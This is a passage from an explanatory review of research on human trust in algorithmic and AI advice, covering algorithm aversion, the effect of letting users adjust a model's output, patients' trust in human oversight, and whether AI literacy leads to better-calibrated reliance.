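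The manuscript also claimed that control makes people more tolerant of errors, but the published article leaves this claim out. The evidence was that, after learning how accurate their forecasts had been, only the people who couldn't adjust the model became significantly less satisfied with their method and less confident in it, although their forecasts had been slightly more accurate than the others'. But participants had also learned about two other methods before the second rating, so those with a fixed model may have liked it less because they had just discovered that they could have been adjusting it.

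So the finding about satisfaction with the method is the best supported of these results. There were no statistically significant differences between the groups in how confident people were that the method had performed well.

Another experiment in the article's supplement suggests that the effect has little to do with algorithms themselves. The researchers offered participants forecasts from either the model or another person who wasn't an expert, and gave the same average error for both. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the model's from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the other person's from 21% to 41%. Participants were less willing to rely on a person than on the model, and control helped about equally in both cases. They seem to have been reluctant mainly to give up their own judgement, which fits Lee and Moray's idea that people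 weigh trust in a machine against confidence in themselves.

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found more evidence against a general dislike of algorithms. In the study, 292 people in Switzerland did the student task, choosing between a model's estimates and another person's after being told that the two were equally accurate on average. When people had to accept the estimates unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. When they could adjust the estimates, this rose by 7 percentage points. This suggests that control may matter a little more for algorithms than for people, contrary to the supplement's result. But the people who could adjust the estimates also knew that 40% of the time they would get the source they hadn't chosen, so control wasn't the only difference between the groups.

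Participants who could adjust the estimates also reported more confidence in the predictions they submitted, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41. This rating applied whether the estimate had come from the model or a person, so it doesn't measure trust in the model. Their confidence was also misplaced, because their adjustments made the predictions less accurate.

### Does the result hold up?

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the basic experiment with a new task and a preregistered plan. Its 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day. The model was off by about 80 bicycles on average. Of the participants who could adjust each of the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 74% chose to use the model, compared with 51% of those who could not change them.

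The table shows the share of people who chose the model over their own forecasts. The first four rows are from Dietvorst and his co-authors, and the last from Bohlen and colleagues. Some participants were in groups that did not make this choice.

| Task and total participants | Fixed model | Adjustable model |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores, laboratory (288) | 32% | 76% (up to 10 percentiles); 73% (overrule 10 of 20) |
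| Airline passengers, online (1,040) | 47% | 75% (up to 5 ranks); 77% (overrule 10 of 20) |
| Test scores, online (816) | 47% | 71%, 71% and 68% (up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles) |
| Test scores, online, supplement (2,014) | 46% | 69% (up to 5 percentiles) |
| Bicycle rentals, online (280) | 51% | 74% (up to 50 bicycles) |

The first experiment had the largest increase, from 32% to 76%. In the online experiments, control raised the share by 21 to 30 points, still a big effect for such a small rule change.

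Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether understanding the model could have the same effect as control. Half the participants saw graphs of how each factor, such as temperature or humidity, affected the model's predictions. Of these, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers didn't check whether people had studied the graphs, and they estimate that reliably detecting an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed would take well over a thousand participants. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that explanations don't help, but it suggests that a brief look at how a model works has much less effect than permission to adjust it.

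In this experiment, people who could adjust the model's predictions freely did no worse than people who could adjust them only within a limit. The first group was off by 100 bicycles on average, the group with the 50-bicycle limit by 110, and the group offered the fixed model by 128. The difference between the first two groups was not significant, and comparing them isn't a fair test of the limit, because people in the limited group could refuse the model altogether and then never saw its predictions. All three groups did worse on average than the model would have done alone.

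### Control over the output and control over the process

People in these experiments changed the model's output, which researchers call outcome control. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) took the idea from procedural justice theory, which is about what makes a procedure feel fair, and built it into an interface for dividing goods. If people value having a say because it makes a procedure feel fair, they might welcome a small adjustment even when it does little to improve the result.

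Process control is influence over how the system works before it gives an answer. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared it with outcome control by repeating an earlier experiment on outcome control and adding new conditions. Some participants could choose the model's training algorithm, and others could change which inputs it used. Choosing the algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but changing the inputs did not. Having both outcome and process control worked no better than having only one.

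That last result fits the finding that a little control has about as much effect as a lot. But in the full paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (2023), Cheng and Chouldechova say that their experiments, run on two crowdsourcing websites, only partly confirm the earlier findings on outcome control, and they draw attention to problems of reproducibility.

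In a more recent experiment on process control in hiring, *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026) asked 181 people to act as team leaders. Participants rated each of three job applicants, saw a recommendation, and then gave a final rating. The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is how far people moved from their first rating towards the recommendation. Someone who first gives 40, sees a recommendation of 80 and settles on 50 has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight of advice is 0.25.

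One group received the recommendations and had no control over the system. A second group could set the system's priorities, such as the importance of work experience, and decide whether it should consider extra information. A third group heard that a colleague had used the AI system to produce the recommendation, and a fourth heard that an experienced colleague had checked the recommendation.

| Group | Average weight of advice | Chance of a difference this large from the first group if there were no real effect |
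|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.06 | |
| User sets priorities | 0.30 | 2.3% |
| Colleague used the AI | 0.25 | 6.8% |
| Colleague checked the AI | 0.33 | 1.1% |

Zysk and colleagues made several comparisons, so they required a probability below 1.25%, and only the effect of the colleague's check met that threshold. But the effect of user control was nearly the same size, and a direct comparison of user control with the two colleague groups found almost no difference. The results therefore don't show that checking works and user control doesn't. The paper also has a discrepancy in its participant numbers, because the main statistical test implies 187 participants but the final sample had 181.

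The settings in the second group had no effect on the recommendations, which the researchers had scripted in advance. If the increase in that group is real, participants' belief that they had control was enough to produce it. All participants already had full outcome control because they could ignore the advice, so the settings may have added less than they otherwise would have. The colleague's check, like the supervisor's parachute jump in the French army, gave users no new control.

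The systems in these experiments, real or scripted, gave a number or a rating that people could adopt, alter or reject. None used a language model. People who ask a chatbot for advice can rewrite the whole answer or ask for another, and they don't usually have to commit to 20 answers before seeing the first, so it is unclear whether the large effect of letting people adjust the advice would carry over to chatbot users.

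### Control that changes almost nothing

These findings raise the worry that an organisation could win acceptance for a system without giving its users real influence. A company could let recruiters set priorities that have no effect, or let forecasters adjust a figure by an amount too small to matter. The users would be happier and follow the system more often, but they would have almost no protection against its mistakes. They might also take the blame for results they could hardly affect.

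Dietvorst and his co-authors defend limited control by its effect on accuracy. Their participants often made the model's forecasts worse, but they argue that this may be acceptable if more people use a model that forecasts better than they do. The gain can be estimated roughly from their figures, using an average error of 24.5 percentiles for people forecasting alone, 18.2 for the fixed model and 17.9 for the model with limited adjustments. If 47% of people accept the fixed model and the rest work alone, the average error is about 21.5. If 70% accept the adjustable model, it falls to about 19.9.

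The gain depends on the model being better than its users. Suppose the model's average error were 30 percentiles and small adjustments made no difference to it. If the same shares of people accepted the model, letting them make those adjustments would raise the overall average error from about 27.1 to 28.4. Fewer people might accept such a bad model, but being able to adjust it slightly wouldn't help them notice that it was bad. Higher acceptance, like the agreement rates in the radiograph example, doesn't show whether people are relying on the model well.

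Real discretion may also lead people to accept a model, which would partly answer the worry. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview, Massey and Simmons describe schools that received a model's recommendations and could change them as much as they liked. The schools were sceptical at first and used the model only partly, but over time they came to follow its recommendations almost without changes. This is an anecdote from people who helped to introduce the model, and it doesn't show whether the schools had checked its advice or had merely got used to it. Still, the schools could have rejected a bad recommendation, while people allowed to change the advice by only two percentiles could not.

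Tight limits are also difficult to apply to yes-or-no decisions. A clinician can't adjust the answer "fracture" by 2%. She could change the software's reported 70% chance of a fracture to 72%, but this would rarely change the treatment. A clinic that wanted to limit her control would have to restrict how many reports she could overrule. In the airline experiment, that kind of limit attracted users but didn't improve their forecasts.

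## Do people affected by a decision trust it more when a human has the final say?

The patient with the sore wrist can't override the fracture software, nor can a loan applicant override the program that scores her application. Researchers call such people decision subjects. They depend on someone else's skill and control, and they rarely see how well that person uses them.

Organisations often try to reassure people affected by a decision by promising that a human will have the final say. The effect of that promise depends on what people compare this arrangement with. Patients tend to prefer a doctor who uses AI over AI alone, but they often trust that doctor less than one who doesn't use AI.

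### Compared with a machine alone

Naomi Aoki tested the promise in an online experiment in 2021. According to the title of her paper, which the University of Tokyo announced, the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop" is important for public trust. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an older experiment by Longoni and colleagues, in which people were offered a free diagnosis of their stress. Of those offered a diagnosis by a human clinician, 40% signed up, compared with 26% of those offered one by a computer, although both groups saw the same accuracy figures.

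Neither experiment shows how much a human matters compared with other kinds of reassurance, such as a regulator's approval. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. At the clinic, a booth would photograph the rash and an AI system would give an initial diagnosis. Each person chose between two such visits six times and rated their trust in both diagnoses each time. Six features of the visits varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one changed the chance that people would choose a visit.

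| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 points |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 points |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 points |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 points |
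| Training data representative of the US population | No information about the data | +11.9 points |
| Approval by the federal regulator, the FDA | No approval | +11.1 points |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a famous hospital | No certification | +11.1 points |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | +7.8 points |

Trust ratings followed nearly the same pattern. Bracic and colleagues conclude that the AI's performance mattered most, but this depends on using AI that is worse than a general practitioner as the baseline. Replacing AI as good as a general practitioner with AI better than a specialist adds only 13.4 points, less than having a clinician present does. A hospital with decent AI would therefore attract more of these respondents by having a clinician present than by greatly improving the AI.

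However, the descriptions only mentioned whether a clinician was present during the visit, not whether the clinician checked the diagnosis or could overrule it. Some respondents may have wanted a person to look at their skin or answer questions, so the 18.4 points don't measure the value of a human final say alone. The visits were also imaginary, and real patients rarely get a list of facts about the software used in their care.

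### Compared with a doctor alone

In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* (Chen and Cui, 2025), 1,762 American adults read about a physician. Saying that the physician used AI lowered their trust and their intention to seek care, compared with not mentioning AI or saying that the physician didn't use it. Both were lowest when the physician was described as using AI "extensively". *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a patient survey about documents for clinical trials, likewise found that trust was highest when humans worked without AI and lowest when AI worked without humans.

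These results cast doubt on the idea that giving a human the final say is enough to secure trust. One explanation is that people question whether a doctor who uses AI is still exercising her own judgement. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany that tested a similar explanation.

In the first, 489 people imagined themselves as patients in four eye consultations. The physician always made the final diagnosis. For one group, she worked without AI. For another, AI highlighted features in images of the patient's retina, and for a third it also suggested a preliminary diagnosis. Average trust in the medical decisions, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.28 without AI, 5.37 with highlighting and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis. Trust was therefore somewhat lower when AI suggested a diagnosis,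 but not when it only highlighted features. People's willingness to follow the physician's advice did not differ significantly between the groups.

Many participants worried that physicians would rely too much on the AI, and some wanted the physician to record her own diagnosis before seeing the suggestion. The second experiment, with 570 people, therefore varied when the physician saw the AI's output. When she saw it together with the images, trust was 0.64 points lower with a suggested diagnosis than with highlighting. When she gave her own assessment first, the gap shrank to about 0.18 points and was no longer significant.

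People seem to want the human to form an independent view as well as make the final decision. The participants were about 25 on average and mostly part-time students with jobs, so older patients with more experience of illness might respond differently.

### When the AI corrects the human

*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) examines the reverse arrangement, in which a machine checks a human expert. The 157 online participants played students planning their courses with an adviser, and could not check the advice themselves. In half the groups, the student chose an invalid course and the adviser at first failed to notice. The adviser then found the mistake by consulting a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the schedule, or received an automatic warning from the assistant. Every student ended up with a correct schedule.

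Missing the mistake damaged trust in the adviser on every measure. Without AI, the adviser's average trustworthiness rating was 85 out of 100 when there was no mistake and 64 when there was one. The table shows how likely participants were to use the adviser again, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Arrangement | No mistake | Adviser missed a mistake at first |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser without AI | 6.36 | 4.39 |
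| Adviser asks the AI to check | 6.10 | 4.89 |
| AI checks automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 |

The drop was smallest with automatic checking, but the differences between the three drops were not statistically significant. With only 22 to 29 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest protective effect.

Participants trusted the AI assistant about as much when it had caught a mistake as when it had found nothing to correct. After a mistake, they rated the team of adviser and AI as less trustworthy and its information as less reliable. They also reported feeling less comfortable relying on the team, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

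The AI in this experiment was always right, and it did not explain its corrections or indicate how certain it was. Participants who already expected it to work would have learned little from seeing it work once. The experiment also can't show what happens when a human catches an AI system's mistake, which is what promises of human oversight are usually about.

Kim and colleagues didn't ask about responsibility directly, but they suggest that people still saw the adviser as the one responsible. If they are right, an expert who keeps the final say may also take most of the blame for any visible failure. People affected by a decision may want a human involved partly so that they have someone to hold responsible. In workshops for *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management*, several participants said human oversight added reassurance and accountability.

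### What people ask for

Surveys find that many people want a human involved, at least in medicine. In a 2024 survey of 10,035 people from a nationally representative American panel, most trusted AI less than physicians (*Survey Finds Most People Trust AI Less Than Physicians*, The ASCO Post). *Patients trust physicians over AI for diagnosis* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that most Americans hesitate to let AI alone diagnose them but are more optimistic when it helps clinicians detect cancer. A hospital survey across 43 countries, cited in *From Assistance to Autonomy*, found mostly favourable views of medical AI and a clear preference for explainable systems supervised by a physician.

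It is less clear what people expect the human to do. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an essay about European regulation, lists several possible reasons for the preference. People may think that a human will catch errors or take account of their circumstances. They may also hope for an explanation, or for a chance to change the decision-maker's mind. These expectations require different kinds of control. A doctor who checks every diagnosis but never meets the patient could satisfy someone who fears mistakes, but not someone who wants to argue her case.

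A stated wish also doesn't show what people would give up for it. All the visits in Bracic and colleagues' study cost the same, and nobody had to choose between AI today and a clinician in six weeks. Epocrates describes a study of 34 adults in Queensland in which participants put rapid, potentially lifesaving care ahead of concerns about data use or the care relationship when someone was acutely ill. The same people might insist on a doctor for a routine appointment but accept a machine in an emergency.

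The wish for a human to have the final say may be weaker outside medicine, where people sometimes have less reason to prefer a human. An applicant who thinks a loan officer is prejudiced might prefer the software. *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people facing financial decisions trusted AI too much because they saw it as a higher authority.

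Vereschak and colleagues also interviewed seven decision subjects and seven practitioners who develop or manage AI systems, in fields including medicine, law and finance. Both groups thought of trust in terms of vulnerability and positive expectations, much as Lee and See do. The practitioners also distinguished trust from trustworthiness, reliance and compliance. Both groups described trust in a system as depending more on the other people involved than on its technical features, so a patient's trust in a medical AI system could depend more on her trust in her doctor than on the software itself.

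Transparency, AI literacy and how much people can interact with a system affected trust differently depending on a person's role. For interaction, this makes sense because an override button can reassure a clinician, while the patient may not know it exists. But the researchers recruited some of their 14 interviewees from colleagues and friends, so the interviews are better for suggesting what matters to people than for showing how common each view is. Vereschak and colleagues also mention an earlier comparison in which people working on AI gave less weight, on average, to responsible-AI values than the general public did. Developers who rely on their own sense of what builds trust may therefore misjudge what the public wants.

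### An assurance that people can't check

In-Mind's essay describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same program, DocBot, to plan treatment. DocBot decides alone at one hospital, while doctors review its plans at the other. In this scenario, DocBot diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors 80%, which raises the question of how often the doctors could tell which of DocBot's answers are wrong.

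Suppose each hospital treats 1,000 patients. DocBot alone gets 900 diagnoses right and 100 wrong. The table adds invented figures for three ways the review might go.

| What the reviewing doctors do | Wrong diagnoses corrected | Right diagnoses spoiled | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review carefully and well | 60 | 20 | 940 |
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Overrule often but badly | 30 | 50 | 880 |

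In all three cases, the hospital could truthfully tell patients that a doctor reviews every diagnosis and has the final say. Patients who prefer this hospital for that reason have a well-founded preference only in the first case. In the third, they would have been better off at the hospital with no review. How often real reviewers resemble those in each row is a separate question about decision quality.

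Patients hear about formal control but have to guess at effective control. They can't see how long the doctor spent on the review, or whether her department head lets her overrule the software. Even a plain written description may not be enough. Participants in Schaffernak and colleagues' second experiment read four consultations that all followed the same procedure. Those who had read about a physician using AI were asked whether she gave her own assessment before seeing its output, and about one in five of those still in the study answered wrongly. The researchers had deliberately made the difference subtle, and including these people didn't change the pattern of results. Still, a patient who is anxious about her eyes will probably notice less than someone reading about the visit for a study.

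The In-Mind article argues that a human's presence alone can create unwarranted trust. It draws on studies of how people react to human involvement, but doesn't report an experiment that compares real oversight with oversight in name only. The hiring experiment in the previous section is consistent with this claim, because participants gave more weight to a scripted recommendation when they heard that an experienced colleague had checked it.

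Misplaced reassurance can also weaken the little control patients have. According to *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, information about endorsement and oversight by regulators and health professionals can make people less likely to feel they need a second opinion. Skipping it saves time and money if the oversight is good, but if the doctor approves whatever the AI suggests, the patient loses a check that might have caught a mistake.

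A hospital could give patients better evidence by publishing how often its reviewers overrule the software and how many of those overrides were right. The number of overrides alone would not be enough, since clinicians A and B overruled the fracture software equally often, but one improved the decisions and the other made them worse. The hospital can learn which overrides were right only by following up the cases.

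## Do people who know more about AI trust it more, or more accurately?

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies, which mostly found that people who know less about AI are keener to use it. Most people expect the opposite. Tully and her co-authors asked social media users, business students and people in an online sample, and between 64% and 74% of each group expected people who know more about AI to be keener. They also asked 36 executives at a large European insurer which customers they would target with new AI products, and all 36 chose those with more AI literacy.

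### Less knowledge, more enthusiasm

Tully and colleagues tested people's knowledge of AI instead of asking them to rate it themselves. In one study, 234 undergraduates answered 25 questions about AI, read a sample of ChatGPT's writing, and rated how far they would use such a program for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its text unchanged). Students who got ten more answers right gave ratings about half a point lower on average. In another study, of 401 people online, those with lower scores also reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months.

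The proposed explanation is that people who know less about AI are more in awe of it. Someone who has no idea how a program can write a love poem may find it magical, while someone who knows about training data and pattern matching is less impressed. If that is right, the gap should shrink for tasks that nobody is surprised to see a machine do. In the last study, with 1,006 participants, people with less AI literacy leaned more towards AI over a human for tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, such as a sense of humour. The gap reversed for tasks that need qualities people and machines share, such as logic, where people with more AI literacy leaned more towards AI.

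Many decision aids do work that looks more like calculation than comedy, such as estimating the chance that a borrower will default. The finding in the article's title may therefore be a poor guide to how loan officers react to such aids.

Wanting to use AI is also different from trusting it. In a study of 1,000 people, those who scored lower on knowledge of AI rated it as less capable (its "performance", in Lee and See's terms) and feared its effect on humanity more, yet they were slightly more interested in AI products. Knowledge may therefore raise people's trust in what AI can do while making them less eager to use it.

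The study that comes closest to measuring trust compared 27 countries. In countries with more AI talent, fewer people agreed that they trust companies using AI as much as other companies. But the researchers measured talent with data such as AI job titles, programming activity and course-taking, which are a poor guide to what the average citizen knows. When they adjusted for each country's level of development, the link between talent and overall enthusiasm for AI shrank by about 40%.

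None of the seven studies taught anyone about AI, so they can't show that learning about it reduces people's enthusiasm. Tully and her co-authors nevertheless warn companies that efforts to demystify AI may make it less appealing. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) acknowledges that stressing AI's magic may also lead customers to overestimate what it can do. For anyone who wants calibrated trust, some loss of appeal is no reason to keep customers from understanding a product.

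### Friend or enemy?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) observed how people with different amounts of AI knowledge used advice. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's.

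After five practice rounds with feedback, each person tried to identify ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. They gave a first answer, and in most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, and they could switch to it or keep their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its recommendation was right.

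Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index of AI background. Knowledge was the score on two quiz questions, familiarity was how much people had heard or read about AI, and experience covered programming and the use of applications that people recognised as AI. Only 25 people got both quiz questions fully right, so knowledge counted for a fifth of the index and the other two measures for two-fifths each.

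They predicted that people with no AI background would be wary of the algorithm, people with a little would rely on it too much, and people with a lot would rely on it about as much as it deserved. This prediction was based on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. The table shows the estimated chance that a person switched answers after advice from the algorithm.

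| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The predicted rise and fall appears, but it is small. The 16% for the combined index also seems to be an extrapolation, since the published coefficients suggest that it corresponds to an index score of 1, and nobody in the sample scored above about 0.9. At the highest scores in the sample, the same formula gives about 19%, nearly the same as for people with no AI background.

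The location of the peak is also uncertain. In the raw averages, people switched most at an index score of about 0.2, which is close to average. The fitted curve peaks at about 0.4, above the scores of three-quarters of the sample. So even if people with a little knowledge switch most, this experiment doesn't show how much knowledge that is.

A bigger problem is that the curve counts every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. It measures how much people relied on the algorithm but not how well, which is where clinicians A and B differed. Calling the low end of the curve "algorithm aversion" and the peak "automation bias" assumes that the right amount of switching lay somewhere in between. In this experiment the algorithm seems to have been right in only about half the rounds, so it is hard to say that people who switched 20% of the time relied on it too little.

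Horowitz and Kahn's appendix has better evidence that knowledge improves reliance. It compares switches that corrected a wrong answer with switches that made a right answer wrong. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of these switches that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. If this holds up, people with more AI background were better at telling which advice to take, not just more or less likely to take it. They may also have been more attentive or better educated in general, and an observational comparison can't separate those explanations.

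Many participants may also have understood the task poorly. On average, participants got 53% of the practice rounds right, while guessing between "friendly" and "enemy" would give 50%. A person who is guessing loses nothing by taking someone else's answer, so some of what looks like automation bias may have been a sensible response to not knowing the answer.

The survey also dates from 2022. Participants counted as having AI experience if they knew they had used it in things like translation sites, voice assistants and film recommendations. Today, that much experience might be near the bottom of any reasonable scale, and the sample would have included few people like today's daily chatbot users.

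### Cadets and civilians

If knowing about AI helps people use advice better, a group that knows much more about AI should do better at the same task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft experiment to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. All were taking a compulsory international relations course, and West Point teaches all its students about AI and how to work with it. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

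| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI knowledge score, from 0 to 1 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Average trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Right answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice from the algorithm | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right advice from the algorithm | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets scored about twice as high on this measure of AI knowledge, but their average trust was almost the same. The paper reports the small difference in trust as statistically significant, using a comparison that counts each person ten times, once for each aircraft. If each person were counted once, the difference would probably not reach the usual threshold for significance.

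The cadets and the public had similar average trust in AI, measured as agreement with seven general statements, but their opinions differed. The cadets were more likely to find AI exciting and to see benefits in it, and much less likely to call it sinister, but they were also more likely to call it dangerous. When asked whether AI is more accurate than humans, more cadets disagreed than agreed, by 7 percentage points, while more of the public agreed than disagreed, by 27 points. This was the only statement about how well AI performs, and the better-informed cadets trusted AI less on it. That seems to conflict with Tully and colleagues' finding that people with more AI literacy think AI is more capable, although being capable is different from being more accurate than a person.

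The cadets switched from a right answer to the algorithm's wrong one less than half as often as the public did, which was the clearest difference between the groups. These figures cover only the five easier rounds, in which people could check the aircraft against a guide.

Kahn and colleagues also give a second pair of rates for the same error, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These come from a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. They are about twice as high mainly because the regression includes only rounds in which the algorithm's advice was wrong, while the lower rates are shares of all the easier rounds with advice. The advice was wrong in roughly half of those rounds. Cadets followed wrong advice 20 times in 516 rounds, or 3.9%, but if the advice was wrong in 258 of those rounds, the rate is 7.8%.

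Even the higher rates probably understate the gap between the cadets and the public. With only two possible answers, a person can switch to a wrong answer only if their first was right, and the cadets' first answers were probably right more often. If people's first answers were as accurate as in practice, the cadets abandoned a right answer about one time in ten when the algorithm contradicted it, and the public about one time in three. These estimates are rough because of the time limits and hidden features, but those are unlikely to change which group abandoned right answers more often.

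### Were the cadets just as stubborn?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice. Rejecting good advice can be just as serious as following bad advice. They cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected the identification.

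The reported 44.4% and 45.1% are weak support for Kahn and colleagues' conclusion, though. They write that they counted only cases where the advice contradicted the person's first answer, but their totals match the number of all easier rounds with advice from the algorithm. If the advice was right in about half of those rounds, people "rejected" right advice about nine times out of ten. Cadets who got 77% of practice rounds right can't have started with the wrong answer that often. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with a person's correct first answer, so there was nothing to switch to.

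A cadet who is usually right will have more such rounds than an unskilled civilian, so equal totals could mean that the cadets were better at accepting corrections when they needed them. Without separate figures for real disagreements, we can't tell whether the two groups rejected good advice equally often.

The cadets also responded to how well tested the adviser was, whether it was a human or an algorithm. According to the paper's discussion, they switched after 8.5% of recommendations from a well-tested adviser and 4.6% from one still being tested, while the public switched at nearly the same rate for both. The summary tables give higher switching rates overall, so the exact levels are doubtful. In the full 2022 sample, Horowitz and Kahn had found that people with above-average trust in AI also responded to the algorithm's testing, while people with low trust largely ignored it.

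Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust. The cadets did use a reasonable clue, since in real life a well-tested system should be more reliable. But in the experiment the researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was right, so the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other, and the clue couldn't have helped the cadets choose the right aircraft.

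### Did education make the difference?

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) treats the comparison as evidence about training. Kahn and colleagues are more careful in the paper itself, saying that the cadets' training appears to make appropriate use more likely but that they can't prove it. Horowitz told Defense One that this training is probably not representative of the wider military.

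The regression gives some reason to doubt that knowledge of AI explains the gap. In rounds with wrong advice, neither a person's AI background nor their trust in AI predicted whether they followed the advice, but being a cadet did, even after the adjustments. If knowing more about AI protected people, the better-informed members of each group should have made fewer errors, and there was no sign of this.

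That isn't conclusive either. Two quiz questions and a few items about programming and everyday apps are a crude test of AI literacy. The regression also tested for a straight-line relationship between AI background and error, although the earlier study had found a curve. If errors rise with a little knowledge and fall with a lot, a straight line fitted to them could be flat.

Skill at the task is a rival explanation. The public did about as well as someone guessing in the practice rounds, and people who can't read an aircraft's features have little reason to stand by their first answer. Yet practice scores did not predict the error in the regression any better than AI background did. Five practice rounds give only a rough estimate of skill, so this doesn't rule skill out, but neither explanation has direct support from the individual data.

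The groups differed in other ways that the regression could not adjust for. West Point selects its students, and cadets who expect to use such systems in combat have a reason to take the exercise seriously. The civilians came from nine countries. Of the 529 cadets invited, 45% completed the survey, and these volunteers may have been more careful than the rest.

The surveys were also three years apart, and in that time ChatGPT appeared and millions of people saw a fluent system make things up. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that identifying an aircraft doesn't require knowledge of technology, and that the average person still knows little about AI. The first point is fair, but the experiment measured reactions to an algorithm's advice, which could have changed a lot. Testing new civilians in 2025 would have dealt with this problem, and testing cadets before and after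 their AI courses would have shown much more about the effect of education.

### Training people and then misleading them

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, designed a randomised trial to measure automation bias in AI-trained physicians who used ChatGPT to help with diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. Each received six fictitious cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. The researchers inserted serious mistakes into the suggestions given to one group and gave the other group suggestions without errors.

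*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial conducted in the summer of 2025 with physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and the group that received flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The physicians had taken a far longer AI course than most users are likely to get, and they were free to ignore the advice.

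Everyone in the trial was trained, so it can't show whether AI training works. Untrained physicians might have done far worse. The trial shows only that, even after the course, physicians did worse with bad advice than with good advice.

Some of that difference may not be automation bias. Suppose a physician would score 70 points without AI and 85 with good advice. If she receives bad advice and rejects all of it, she scores 70. She has judged the advice perfectly, but she scores 15 points lower than a colleague who received good advice and scored 85. The trial would have needed a third group working without AI to separate the harm done by wrong advice from the loss of right advice.

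Other research on trained physicians has the same limit. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in which all 60 participants had received AI training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, and more recent work suggesting that AI support may help more when it comes with AI-literacy training. That is encouraging, but the trials also differ in their doctors and cases. A direct test would give the training to a random half of the physicians and then show all of them a mixture of right and wrong AI advice. It would measure how often each half accepted the right advice and rejected the wrong advice, since training that only made physicians warier of AI would improve only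 their rejection of wrong advice.

### Knowing which answer is wrong

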